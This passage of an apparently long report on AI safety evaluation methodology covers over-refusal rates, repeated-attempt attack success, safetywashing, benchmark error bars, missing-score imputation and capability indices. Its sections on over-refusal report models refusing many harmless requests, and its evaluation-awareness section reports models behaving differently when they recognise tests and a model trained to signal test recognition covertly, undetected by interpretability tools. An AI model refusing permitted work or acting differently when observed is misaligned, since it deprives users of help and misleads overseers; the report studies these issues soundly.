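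Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 models found that the effect in the table also occurs in real models. The single-attempt rate stayed around 20% under most of the settings they tried, but the rate for 49 attempts varied far more because some settings gave many requests a small chance of success instead of almost none.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety, compared the public evidence on ten leading models, and found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to such models. Organisations assume different kinds of attacker, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges. The paper recommends choosing the numbers of attempts in advance and reporting results for each. A single attempt reasonably models a curious user, but someone determined to cause harm may try hundreds of times unless the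 provider blocks the account.

Even a perfect score has to be read alongside the number of tries. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a type of harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers. A lab that runs AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, and gets no harmful answers can claim only that the rate is below about one in 174.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can get a perfect score on a test of harmful compliance by refusing everything. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how often it refuses harmless requests, and they should report the two rates separately.

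One test that Gringras used has 125 requests that a model should refuse and 375 that it should answer. The overall score is the share of requests the model handles correctly. Three hypothetical models show what this score can hide.

| Model's behaviour | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Refuses every harmful request and a third of the harmless ones | 0% | 33% | 75% |
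| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 25% |

The first two models have the same score, although one helps with every harmful request and the other with none. A reader who has both rates can see that neither model is better in every respect and that the choice between them depends on the use.

The cautious model in the table is plausible. On average, the six models that Gringras tested refused 30.9% of the harmless requests. Two-thirds of those requests came from a set chosen to be difficult, so the models would probably refuse far fewer in ordinary use. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite work in which the same model refused between 13% and 58% of harmless requests, depending on the benchmark. For a fair comparison, every model should get the same harmless requests as well as the same harmful ones.

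### A low score can have several causes

A model may rarely give harmful answers because it refuses, or because it complies but answers badly. Scorers that look for specific harmful details will mark a vague, incompetent answer as safe. For a weak model, such a test partly measures ability, and the safety score could get worse as the model improves, even if it refuses just as often.

Refusal training also makes safety scores harder to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* distinguishes "behavioral safety", the refusal of particular wordings, from "structural safety", a general tendency to avoid harm. If a developer trained its model on requests like those in a public benchmark, a low score there may reflect only behavioral safety. This is the safety version of task familiarity. The paper recommends testing reworded requests and reporting the gap between results on known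 and new attacks. A model that has learned to refuse only familiar wordings should do much worse on the new attacks.

Training also affects how much the choice of scorer matters. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the scorer affected scores more than the request did, with the largest gap for abliterated models and models fine-tuned for a particular field. The two effects were closer in size for ordinary instruction-tuned models, whose answers varied less. A scorer that works well on models with standard refusal training may therefore be less reliable on models with weakened refusals.

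### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make a common protocol measure different things in different models. If one model recognises the test and becomes more cautious, its score describes how it behaves in tests, while the score of a model that doesn't recognise the test may be a better guide to ordinary use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions, and used both a judge model and a keyword scorer to measure how often they complied.

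| Introduction to the request | Compliance, judge model | Compliance, keyword scorer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |

Telling models about a grader made them more cautious on average. But telling them the situation was real had a slightly larger effect, so this added caution isn't good evidence that models behave well just for tests. They may become more careful whenever an introduction draws attention to the consequences.

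For comparisons, the variation in the wording's effect between models matters more than the average effect. Presenting the request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points, and the introductions about graders and real situations lowered other models' compliance by as much as 44 points. When the judge model scored the responses, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a significant effect. The keyword scorer detected only one, so an evaluator using it would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

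Models also differ in how well they recognise tests, partly because of their training. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and 24 did better than chance. Instruction tuning improved performance more than increasing model size did. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied the Olmo models, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage of training. They found that the internal signal separating tests from real conversations was already present after pretraining and became clearer after supervised fine-tuning.

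Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but this count can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
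| Mentioned the test without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Evaluation awareness fell sharply between the two models on the first measure but more than tripled on the second. Neither directly measures whether a model was aware of the test while taking it, because the model might not realize it was being tested until someone asks.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. When they reminded the model of this rule's fictional background, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and 14.8% of its answers to real users. This model evidently recognised exam questions much more easily than safety tests, although other models may rely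 on different cues.

They then used the sign to test three kinds of tool for reading a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. Heidari and colleagues also found that internal signals of awareness in six open models correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with what the models wrote. Evaluators therefore have no dependable way to measure awareness in each model and adjust the scores for it.

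It is also unclear how large the adjustment should be. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which such changes had little or no effect on open models' answers. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside organisation declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

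### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company could compare its rival's models with its own on the same tests, many of which outsiders could not run.

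The results again show why refusals need a second measure. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more false answers. Claude would therefore do better on a count of false answers alone, but might not on a count of useful answers. On Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with simulated misuse.

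Each company chose its own tests, scenarios and graders, so the exercise was not a common protocol. Each also knew its own models much better than its rival's, and had more access to its own. OpenAI cautioned that these differences made exact comparison difficult. Both companies also relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models for the tests, so the results apply to the models rather than the products.

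### Is the test measuring safety or capability?

Some safety benchmarks largely track general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured this across 26 chat models. It combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. It then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher meant safer.

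| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written attacks on HarmBench | Resisting the attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
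| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, so TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks typically correlated with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely tracked capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents capability gains as progress on safety.

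The correlation doesn't establish the cause, because developers with the resources to train stronger models may also do more safety training. But TruthfulQA's correlation was still 0.70 among base models, before any safety training, so such training can't be the whole explanation. A gain in capability can also make a model safer, since a model with fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer people. The correlation is therefore a bigger problem for someone who wants to know whether a developer's safety work succeeded than for someone who only wants accurate answers.

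Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as a reason to suspect that measured safety may not be separable from general model quality. That interpretation fits TruthfulQA better than tests of harmful requests. Resistance to attacks had only a weak negative correlation with capability, so a ranking on such a test is unlikely to simply reflect capability.

These correlations may not hold for newer models. In 2024, more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, but in a later multiple-choice test by Gringras, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion 57% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 42%, compared with 15% for the weaker Llama 4 Maverick. He tested only five models this way, and his questions may differ from those in the earlier study.

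### Does a safe model on one test look safe on the next?

Gringras gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. In a smaller experiment, he asked 220 questions, some on general knowledge, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Which of the top two models ranked first on sycophancy depended on the format.

| Model | Resisted the user's opinion, multiple choice | Resisted the user's opinion, open-ended |
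|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |

In Gringras's comparison of five models, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions raised scores by 19.6 points on sycophancy and 4.8 on bias but lowered them by 9.2 on MMLU, so no fixed adjustment would work for all tests. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so the differences come from some mixture of format and grading. Gringras discloses that Opus 4.6 did much of the work on his test software, which is a good reason for another team to repeat the comparison.

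Gringras also estimated how well a model's average safety score would predict its standing on other benchmarks and scaffolds. He used a generalisability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, like the reliability figure that Hardy and colleagues calculated for agent benchmarks. He first reported 0.00, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite as "near-zero". After he removed faulty records, including 2,000 answers from the wrong Gemini model, the estimate rose to 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

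With an interval that wide, the average could be useless or very good. The estimate comes from only five models, because a sixth had no valid sycophancy results. It supports Gringras's conclusion that nobody should decide whether to release a model on the basis of this average, but five models are too few to show that safety scores never generalise. Gringras estimates that tripling the number of benchmarks to 12 and doubling the number of setups to eight would raise the coefficient only to about 0.51.

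## What do sampling error and estimated entries do to a comparison?

Because of sampling error, two equally good models will rarely get exactly the same score, even with the same setup and a perfect grader. Statisticians have good formulas for this error. Comparison tables often also include estimates where no direct result was available, and the error in those estimates is much harder to measure.

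### The error in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error describes how much a score would typically vary from one draw to the next. If each answer is simply right or wrong, it is:

**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 75% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is about 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points either side of the score.

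The difference between two scores contains the errors of both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

**√(SE_A² + SE_B²)**

For two models scoring near 75%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so one model would have to lead by about 8.5 points for the lead to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

The errors are not independent if both models answered the same questions. An easy set of questions raises both scores, so that shared luck cancels. The paired formula takes this into account:

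**√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)**

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If r is 0.5 and both standard errors are 3.1 points, the last term equals 3.1², so the standard error of the difference is √(3.1²), or 3.1 points. The lead needed for significance falls from 8.5 points to about 6 without further testing.

In his worked example, Miller understates this benefit. He says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but his own formula gives a half. Because of this error, he also says that an evaluator needs 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, when his assumptions require only about 727.

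### Why published averages are not enough

The paired formula requires r, which can't be calculated from two averages. Suppose model A gets 156 of the 198 questions right and model B gets 140, a lead of 8.1 points. Those totals could come from very different sets of answers, which could give different values of r.

| | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by standard error |
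|---|---|---|---|---|
| The models mostly fail the same questions | 26 | 10 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Their failures are almost unrelated | 45 | 29 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

The lead is significant in the first case but not in the second, where the ratio is just below 1.96. A reader who has only the totals can't tell which case applies.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is close to the standard error of a single model's score. For two models with similar scores, this is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.5. Readers can use this finding as a rule of thumb, but it comes from tests that mark answers for correctness and may not hold for safety tests. Wang also found some exceptions among the tests he studied. He recommends that leaderboards release results for individual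 questions so that others can measure the error directly.

Question-level results would also have improved Epoch AI's check of developers' GPQA-Diamond scores. Epoch's standard errors allow for luck in the choice of questions. But Epoch and the developers tested the same model on the same questions, so this luck should cancel, leaving only the variation in the model's answers. A paired test, which compares results question by question, could probably have detected smaller gaps than Epoch's test did.

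### Repeated runs

Running a test several times reduces the error from a model's varying answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Miller separates the two:

**variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within questions ÷ K) ÷ n**

In one example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. On 198 such questions, the standard error would be 3.6 points with one run and 2.5 with four. It would never fall below 2.1, however many runs the evaluator did.

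Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed much of the noise from the choice of questions. Wang gives approximate figures for a model that solves about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval.

| Comparison | Lead needed for significance, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
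| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2–4 |

Evaluators can misuse repeated runs by counting every answer as a separate question. Sixteen runs of GPQA-Diamond produce 3,168 answers, which would give a model scoring 75% a standard error of only 0.8 points, but the benchmark has only 198 questions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, avoids this error by grouping answers by question when it estimates uncertainty.

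The other mistake is to report only the variation between runs, as Wang says Terminal-Bench did. He imagines two models that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Their scores don't vary between runs, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Reporting only the variation between runs is enough only when the questions on the test are the only ones that matter, as in a driving test whose full list of questions is public.

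An evaluator could make the runs agree by setting the temperature to zero, but Miller advises against this because it can change the score. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across a set of true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one-third and 100%. Its average score is 66.7%. At zero temperature, it always gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. That answer is right for 75% of the questions, so the score rises by about 8 points even though the model is unchanged.

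### Questions that come in groups

The standard formula also assumes that each question is drawn independently. Reading tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, as do multilingual tests that translate one problem into many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without accounting for such groups of related questions.

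| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Standard error ignoring groups | Standard error allowing for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the true standard error is three times the naive one, so the 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. Coding benchmarks may have the same problem. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that knows one project's code well may do well on many of its tasks.

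Errors of this size may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. The correct standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

### Ranking many models

A significance test at the 5% level will wrongly find a difference between two equal models 5% of the time. The chance of at least one such error grows quickly on a leaderboard, where ten models make 45 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to about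 4%.

He then compared six real models with roughly 7 billion parameters each on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did afterwards. One of those three was borderline, since a second reasonable method gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cutoff of 0.0033.

For ten models on GPQA-Diamond, with a paired standard error of 3.1 points, correcting for multiple comparisons raises the lead needed for significance from about 6 points to 10. Most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard are smaller than that. Tests with more questions can detect smaller differences. *MuSeToM* (2026), which tests how models revise their beliefs, has 2,415 items based on 221 stories. It compared 18 models with people, keeping each story's items together and correcting for all 36 comparisons. People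 were significantly more accurate in every comparison.

### A table with estimated entries

These methods need a measured score for every model, which many tables lack. One example is the table in Ulurmak and Kurban's review, which covers ten models and seven indicators: capability, resistance to attack in one attempt and in 100 attempts, resistance to sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability. Ulurmak and Kurban took the evidence from public sources that used different protocols and converted it to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. They present the table as an illustration and warn against using it as a ranking.

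The table of scores marks 13 of the 70 entries as estimated. A second table, which describes the source of each entry, labels 27 "estimated" and five "mixed", meaning they combine reported and estimated parts. The entries for the four behavioural indicators are below, with their average, which Ulurmak and Kurban call Core Safety. A dagger (†) marks entries that both tables treat as estimated, and a double dagger (‡) marks those that only the table of sources does.

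| Model | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | Sycophancy | Privacy | Core Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.95 | 0.40‡ | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.723 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.94 | 0.35‡ | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.695 |
| Llama 4 | 0.84 | 0.52‡ | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.665 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.86 | 0.48‡ | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.655 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.90 | 0.20‡ | 0.75 | 0.50‡ | 0.588 |
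| Grok 4 | 0.80† | 0.22† | 0.72† | 0.45† | 0.548 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.74† | 0.22‡ | 0.68 | 0.40† | 0.510 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.72† | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.42† | 0.498 |
| Phi-4 | 0.70 | 0.18‡ | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.478 |

Ulurmak and Kurban call the two kinds of label "analytically distinct", and it makes sense to have both. One marks a score as an estimate, while the source label shows whether a direct public figure supports it. A transparency rating, for example, might be based on indirect evidence without substituting for a missing test result.

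In the table of scores, only Grok 4's entry in the 100-attempt column is marked, but the table of sources labels eight of the column's ten entries as estimated. A reader who saw only the scores would badly misjudge the column. Neither table shows how Ulurmak and Kurban arrived at GPT-5.3's 0.40, for instance. They warn elsewhere against extrapolating from one attempt to many, because the same single-attempt rate can go with very different rates over 100 attempts.

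The source labels can also mislead on their own. The table of scores marks five of the ten capability entries as estimated, but all ten are labeled "reported/mixed", which sounds like full coverage. The table of sources lists 32 of the 70 entries as at least partly estimated, and 19 of these have no mark in the table of scores.

### What an average can hide

Grok 4's Core Safety score shows how errors in estimates carry through to a composite, a single score that combines several others. All four of its parts are estimates:

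(0.80 + 0.22 + 0.72 + 0.45) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.548

This puts Grok seventh. If all four entries were 0.10 too low, its score would be 0.648 and it would be sixth. If they were all 0.10 too high, its score would be 0.448 and it would be last. The 0.10 is illustrative, not Ulurmak and Kurban's estimate of the error. Independent errors would partly cancel, so a typical error of 0.10 in each entry would produce an error of about 0.05 in the average. But the errors may well be in the same direction if someone based all four estimates on the same general impression of the model.

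First place is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 leads GPT-5.3 by 0.022, and GPT-5.3's 100-attempt score is an indirect value. GPT-5.3 would overtake Claude if that score were really above 0.49 instead of 0.40. In the table of scores, neither the 100-attempt score nor GPT-5.3's composite is marked. The composites for Qwen and DeepSeek are also unmarked, although each includes two marked entries and should therefore be marked, according to the table's caption.

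Even with perfect data, the ranking would depend on how the composite weights its parts. Core Safety gives its four parts equal weight, but the parts that vary most between models have the most influence on the order. Privacy scores span 0.40 and 100-attempt scores span 0.37, while one-attempt scores span 0.25 and sycophancy scores span 0.23, so Core Safety depends heavily on the 100-attempt scores, most of which are estimates. If the 100-attempt score had slightly more than half of the total weight and the other three parts shared the rest equally, Llama 4 would rank first.

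### Why an entry is missing

The damage done by a missing score depends on why it is missing. Statisticians follow Donald Rubin in distinguishing three cases, which *How to rank imputation methods?* (2025) defines as follows:

- **Missing completely at random:** the gap has nothing to do with any of the data. A server might fail during a few randomly chosen tests.
- **Missing at random:** whether the score is missing depends only on data that we do have. An evaluator might test only the models with high coding scores on an expensive benchmark for agents. Despite the name, these gaps aren't random, but the coding scores can help predict the missing results.
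- **Missing not at random:** the gap depends on the missing value itself, even after taking the available data into account. The obvious example is a developer who runs a test, dislikes the result and doesn't publish it.

The third case is a serious possibility for public scores. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats entries in public benchmark tables in general as missing not at random, because researchers choose which standard datasets to report.

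### Leaving out the gaps

The simplest approach is complete-case analysis, which uses only the models, or only the tests, with no missing entries. It works well when few entries are missing. *SlopBench* (2026), which tests 18 models for repetitive writing, lacked 1.15% of its outputs, all from three models. It also rescored the models on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed. Seven models in the middle of the ranking moved, but each stayed within its published range of ranks.

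With Ulurmak and Kurban's data, the result of this approach depends on which table's labels the analyst uses. In the table of scores, five of the ten models have no marked entries. In the table of sources, only Claude Opus 4.5 has a directly reported value for all seven indicators, so there is no second model to compare it with.

*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) argues that discarding incomplete systems or tasks can bias a ranking, and proposes a method based on ranks instead. If A beats B on a task and C's result is missing, C could have come first, second or last. The method gives these three orders equal weight, so C beats A in one-third of them and B in two-thirds. It then combines these results across tasks. This uses all the available comparisons, but it overrates C if C's developer withheld the result because C came last.

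### Filling the gaps once

Imputation replaces each missing entry with a plausible value. Single imputation fills each gap once, with an average or a prediction, and then treats the table as if it were complete.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, show how well missing scores can be predicted. The public scores they collected for 84 models on 133 benchmarks covered only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, first predicts a score from the model's usual performance and the benchmark's usual scores, then adjusts it using two patterns in how models' strengths vary across benchmarks.

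To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. The median error was 4.6 points. When they filled in the leaderboards with these predictions, 83.8% of pairs of models were in the right order. The share was 92.1% for pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart.

This accuracy is useful for deciding which tests to run, but it isn't enough for a precise ranking, since about one pair in six ends up in the wrong order. With ten known scores for a newly released model, the median error falls to 2.57 points, but this figure understates the prediction error because it counts the ten known scores as predictions with no error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that BenchPress predicts scores in line with the mixed public record, which may differ from the results of a controlled test.

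A larger problem is that all the hidden scores had been published, so they provide little evidence of how well the method predicts results that developers kept to themselves. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which tests a different way to predict benchmark scores, also notes that the natural gaps in a table provide no true values to check against.

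Imputed scores can also create false patterns. If an analyst fills in missing safety scores by predicting them from capability scores and then measures the correlation between safety and capability, part of that correlation will come from the predictions.

### Filling the gaps many times

Multiple imputation is meant to preserve the uncertainty that single imputation hides:

1. The analyst fills each gap with a random draw from a range of plausible values, which gives a complete table.
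2. The analyst repeats this to make several tables, and calculates the result of interest in each.
3. The average of those results is the final estimate, and Rubin's formula gives its variance.

The formula is:

**T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B**

T is the total variance and m is the number of completed tables. W is the average variance within each table, which reflects sampling error. B is the variance of the results between tables, which reflects uncertainty about the missing entries.

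Suppose five completed tables give Grok 4 Core Safety scores of 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.03. These figures are invented. W is 0.03², or 0.0009, and B is 0.00625, so:

T = 0.0009 + 1.2 × 0.00625 = 0.0084

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.09. Single imputation would have given 0.03, making the score look three times as precise as it is.

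### What selective publication does to each method

Multiple imputation gives the right answer only if the range of plausible values is right. The analyst usually estimates that range from the observed scores and assumes that the other scores are missing at random, which is false when scores are published selectively.

Ten hypothetical models have true scores of 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95. Their developers publish only scores of 75 or more, and no other information about the models is available.

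| Method | Estimated average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten scores measured | 72.5 | 4.8 |
| Complete-case analysis of the five published scores | 85 | 3.5 |
| Single imputation with the published average | 85 | 1.7 |
| Multiple imputation based on the published scores | About 85 | 3.5 or more |

All three methods overestimate the average by 12.5 points. Complete-case analysis leaves out the weaker models. Single imputation makes the wrong average look more precise by adding five identical imputed scores, and it assigns 85 to a model that scored 50. Multiple imputation produces a more realistic standard error around the same wrong average. Related scores, such as results on similar benchmarks, would help the imputation methods to the extent that they predict the low results, but developers may have published those selectively too.

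Missing scores can also change rankings. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment that removed three-quarters of the known scores for 30 models and measured how far their ranks moved. The average shift was 3.7 places when scores were removed at random, 5.0 when high scores were much more likely to remain, and 6.6 when low scores were much more likely to remain. The experiment cannot show which scores are missing from real tables or why.

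Some statistical methods try to correct for selective publication by modelling the decision to publish a score along with the score itself. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* tried one on public benchmark tables. In 8 of 13 attempts, the model produced a perfect correlation between publication and score, a sign that the data could not support it. The other estimates differed on whether researchers tend to report better or worse results. The method needs some factor that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. The paper suggests page limits or dataset release dates, but nobody has yet shown that these work.

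A more modest option is to calculate the result under opposite assumptions about the missing data. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies whether language models can report on their own computation, had some answers that its software could not read. Leaving them out gave a result of 0.022, and counting them as no evidence gave −0.061. The paper therefore doesn't treat either sign as meaningful. An analyst could do the same for a table of models by giving the missing entries their lowest and highest plausible values and reporting which rankings stay the same.

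### Correlations in a small panel

Researchers also use tables of models to ask whether more capable models are safer. The number of models then matters more than the number of questions, because each model supplies only one point. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r among n models comes from transforming r to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

**tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3))**

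With ten models and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.63 to 0.63, so the data would be compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Narrowing the interval to ±0.20 would take about 97 models. These figures understate the uncertainty because they assume that the models are an independent random sample, whereas Ulurmak and Kurban chose theirs deliberately.

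The rounded entries in Ulurmak and Kurban's table give a correlation of about 0.23 between capability and 100-attempt resistance, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.75. This is consistent with their conclusion that the relationship could be negative, zero or positive. The interval accounts for the small number of models but not for errors in the estimated entries.

Ulurmak and Kurban did not report complete-case or multiple-imputation analyses, or test how errors in the estimates would affect the results. They recommend all three but say these need the unrounded inputs. Rounding is a weak reason to omit them, because it changes an entry by at most 0.005, far less than the plausible error in an estimate, and the check on Grok 4 above needed only the rounded figures. They also refer to a leave-one-out check, which recalculates a result with each model removed in turn, but the section they cite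 does not contain it.

The correlation of 0.23 falls to 0.04 without Phi-4 and rises to 0.43 without DeepSeek V3.2. It can't be recomputed from reported scores alone, because Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model for which the table of sources lists both capability and 100-attempt resistance as reported. Ulurmak and Kurban call for measuring version-locked models directly under a common protocol, and for this question no statistical correction to their table could replace that.

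## Can scores from different tests be put on one scale afterwards?

Besides predicting missing scores, evaluators can compare models that took different tests by linking the tests. Linking puts results from two tests on one scale by using models or questions that the tests have in common. It usually relies on item response theory, a branch of statistics that treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that psychologists developed the theory to separate ability from difficulty.

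Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their formula is:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that the slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Questions of similar difficulty separate models well over a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

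Rearranging the formula converts a score into a capability:

**C = D + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ α**

Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 1. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has a capability of 0 + ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), or about 1. A model that scores 50% on the harder one has a capability of 1 + ln(1), which is also 1. The two models are equally capable, although their scores differ by 23 points.

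### Why some models must take both tests

Analysts don't know the tests' difficulties in advance, so they have to estimate them from models that took both tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists two scores for GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting: 78% on a set of mock AIME problems and 19% on FrontierMath. If a model has only one level of capability, as the formula assumes, a gap like this must come from differences between the benchmarks.

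But one shared model is not enough, because a benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The table shows expected scores for two models on the easier test from the example above and on the harder test with two possible slopes.

| Capability of the model | Easier test | Harder test, slope 1 | Harder test, slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 88% |

The weaker model scores 50% on the harder test with either slope, so only the stronger model's score can show which slope is right. Even if scores had no errors, at least two models of different capability would have to take both tests to link them. Real scores have errors, so a reliable link needs more models.

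If no model took both tests, and no third test connects them, the results cannot be linked. Suppose one group of models took only the easier test and another group took only the harder one. Adding 5 to the harder test's difficulty and to the capability of every model that took it would leave every value of C − D unchanged, and therefore every expected score. The data would fit equally well whether the second group was far ahead of the first or far behind.

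Software may still produce an answer when the groups are unconnected. Ho and colleagues choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared differences between expected and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. No test result could determine how unconnected groups compare, so the penalty would determine the comparison.

The same problem affects the scale as a whole. Expected scores stay the same if you add a constant to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

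### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups, and others from outside sources, which often used different scaffolds for different models. If a model had several scores on a benchmark under different settings, they used the highest.

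Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it says combines 41 benchmarks. The ECI uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some values from September 2026, with 90% intervals that Epoch AI calculated by refitting the index to 500 resampled datasets.

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
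| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
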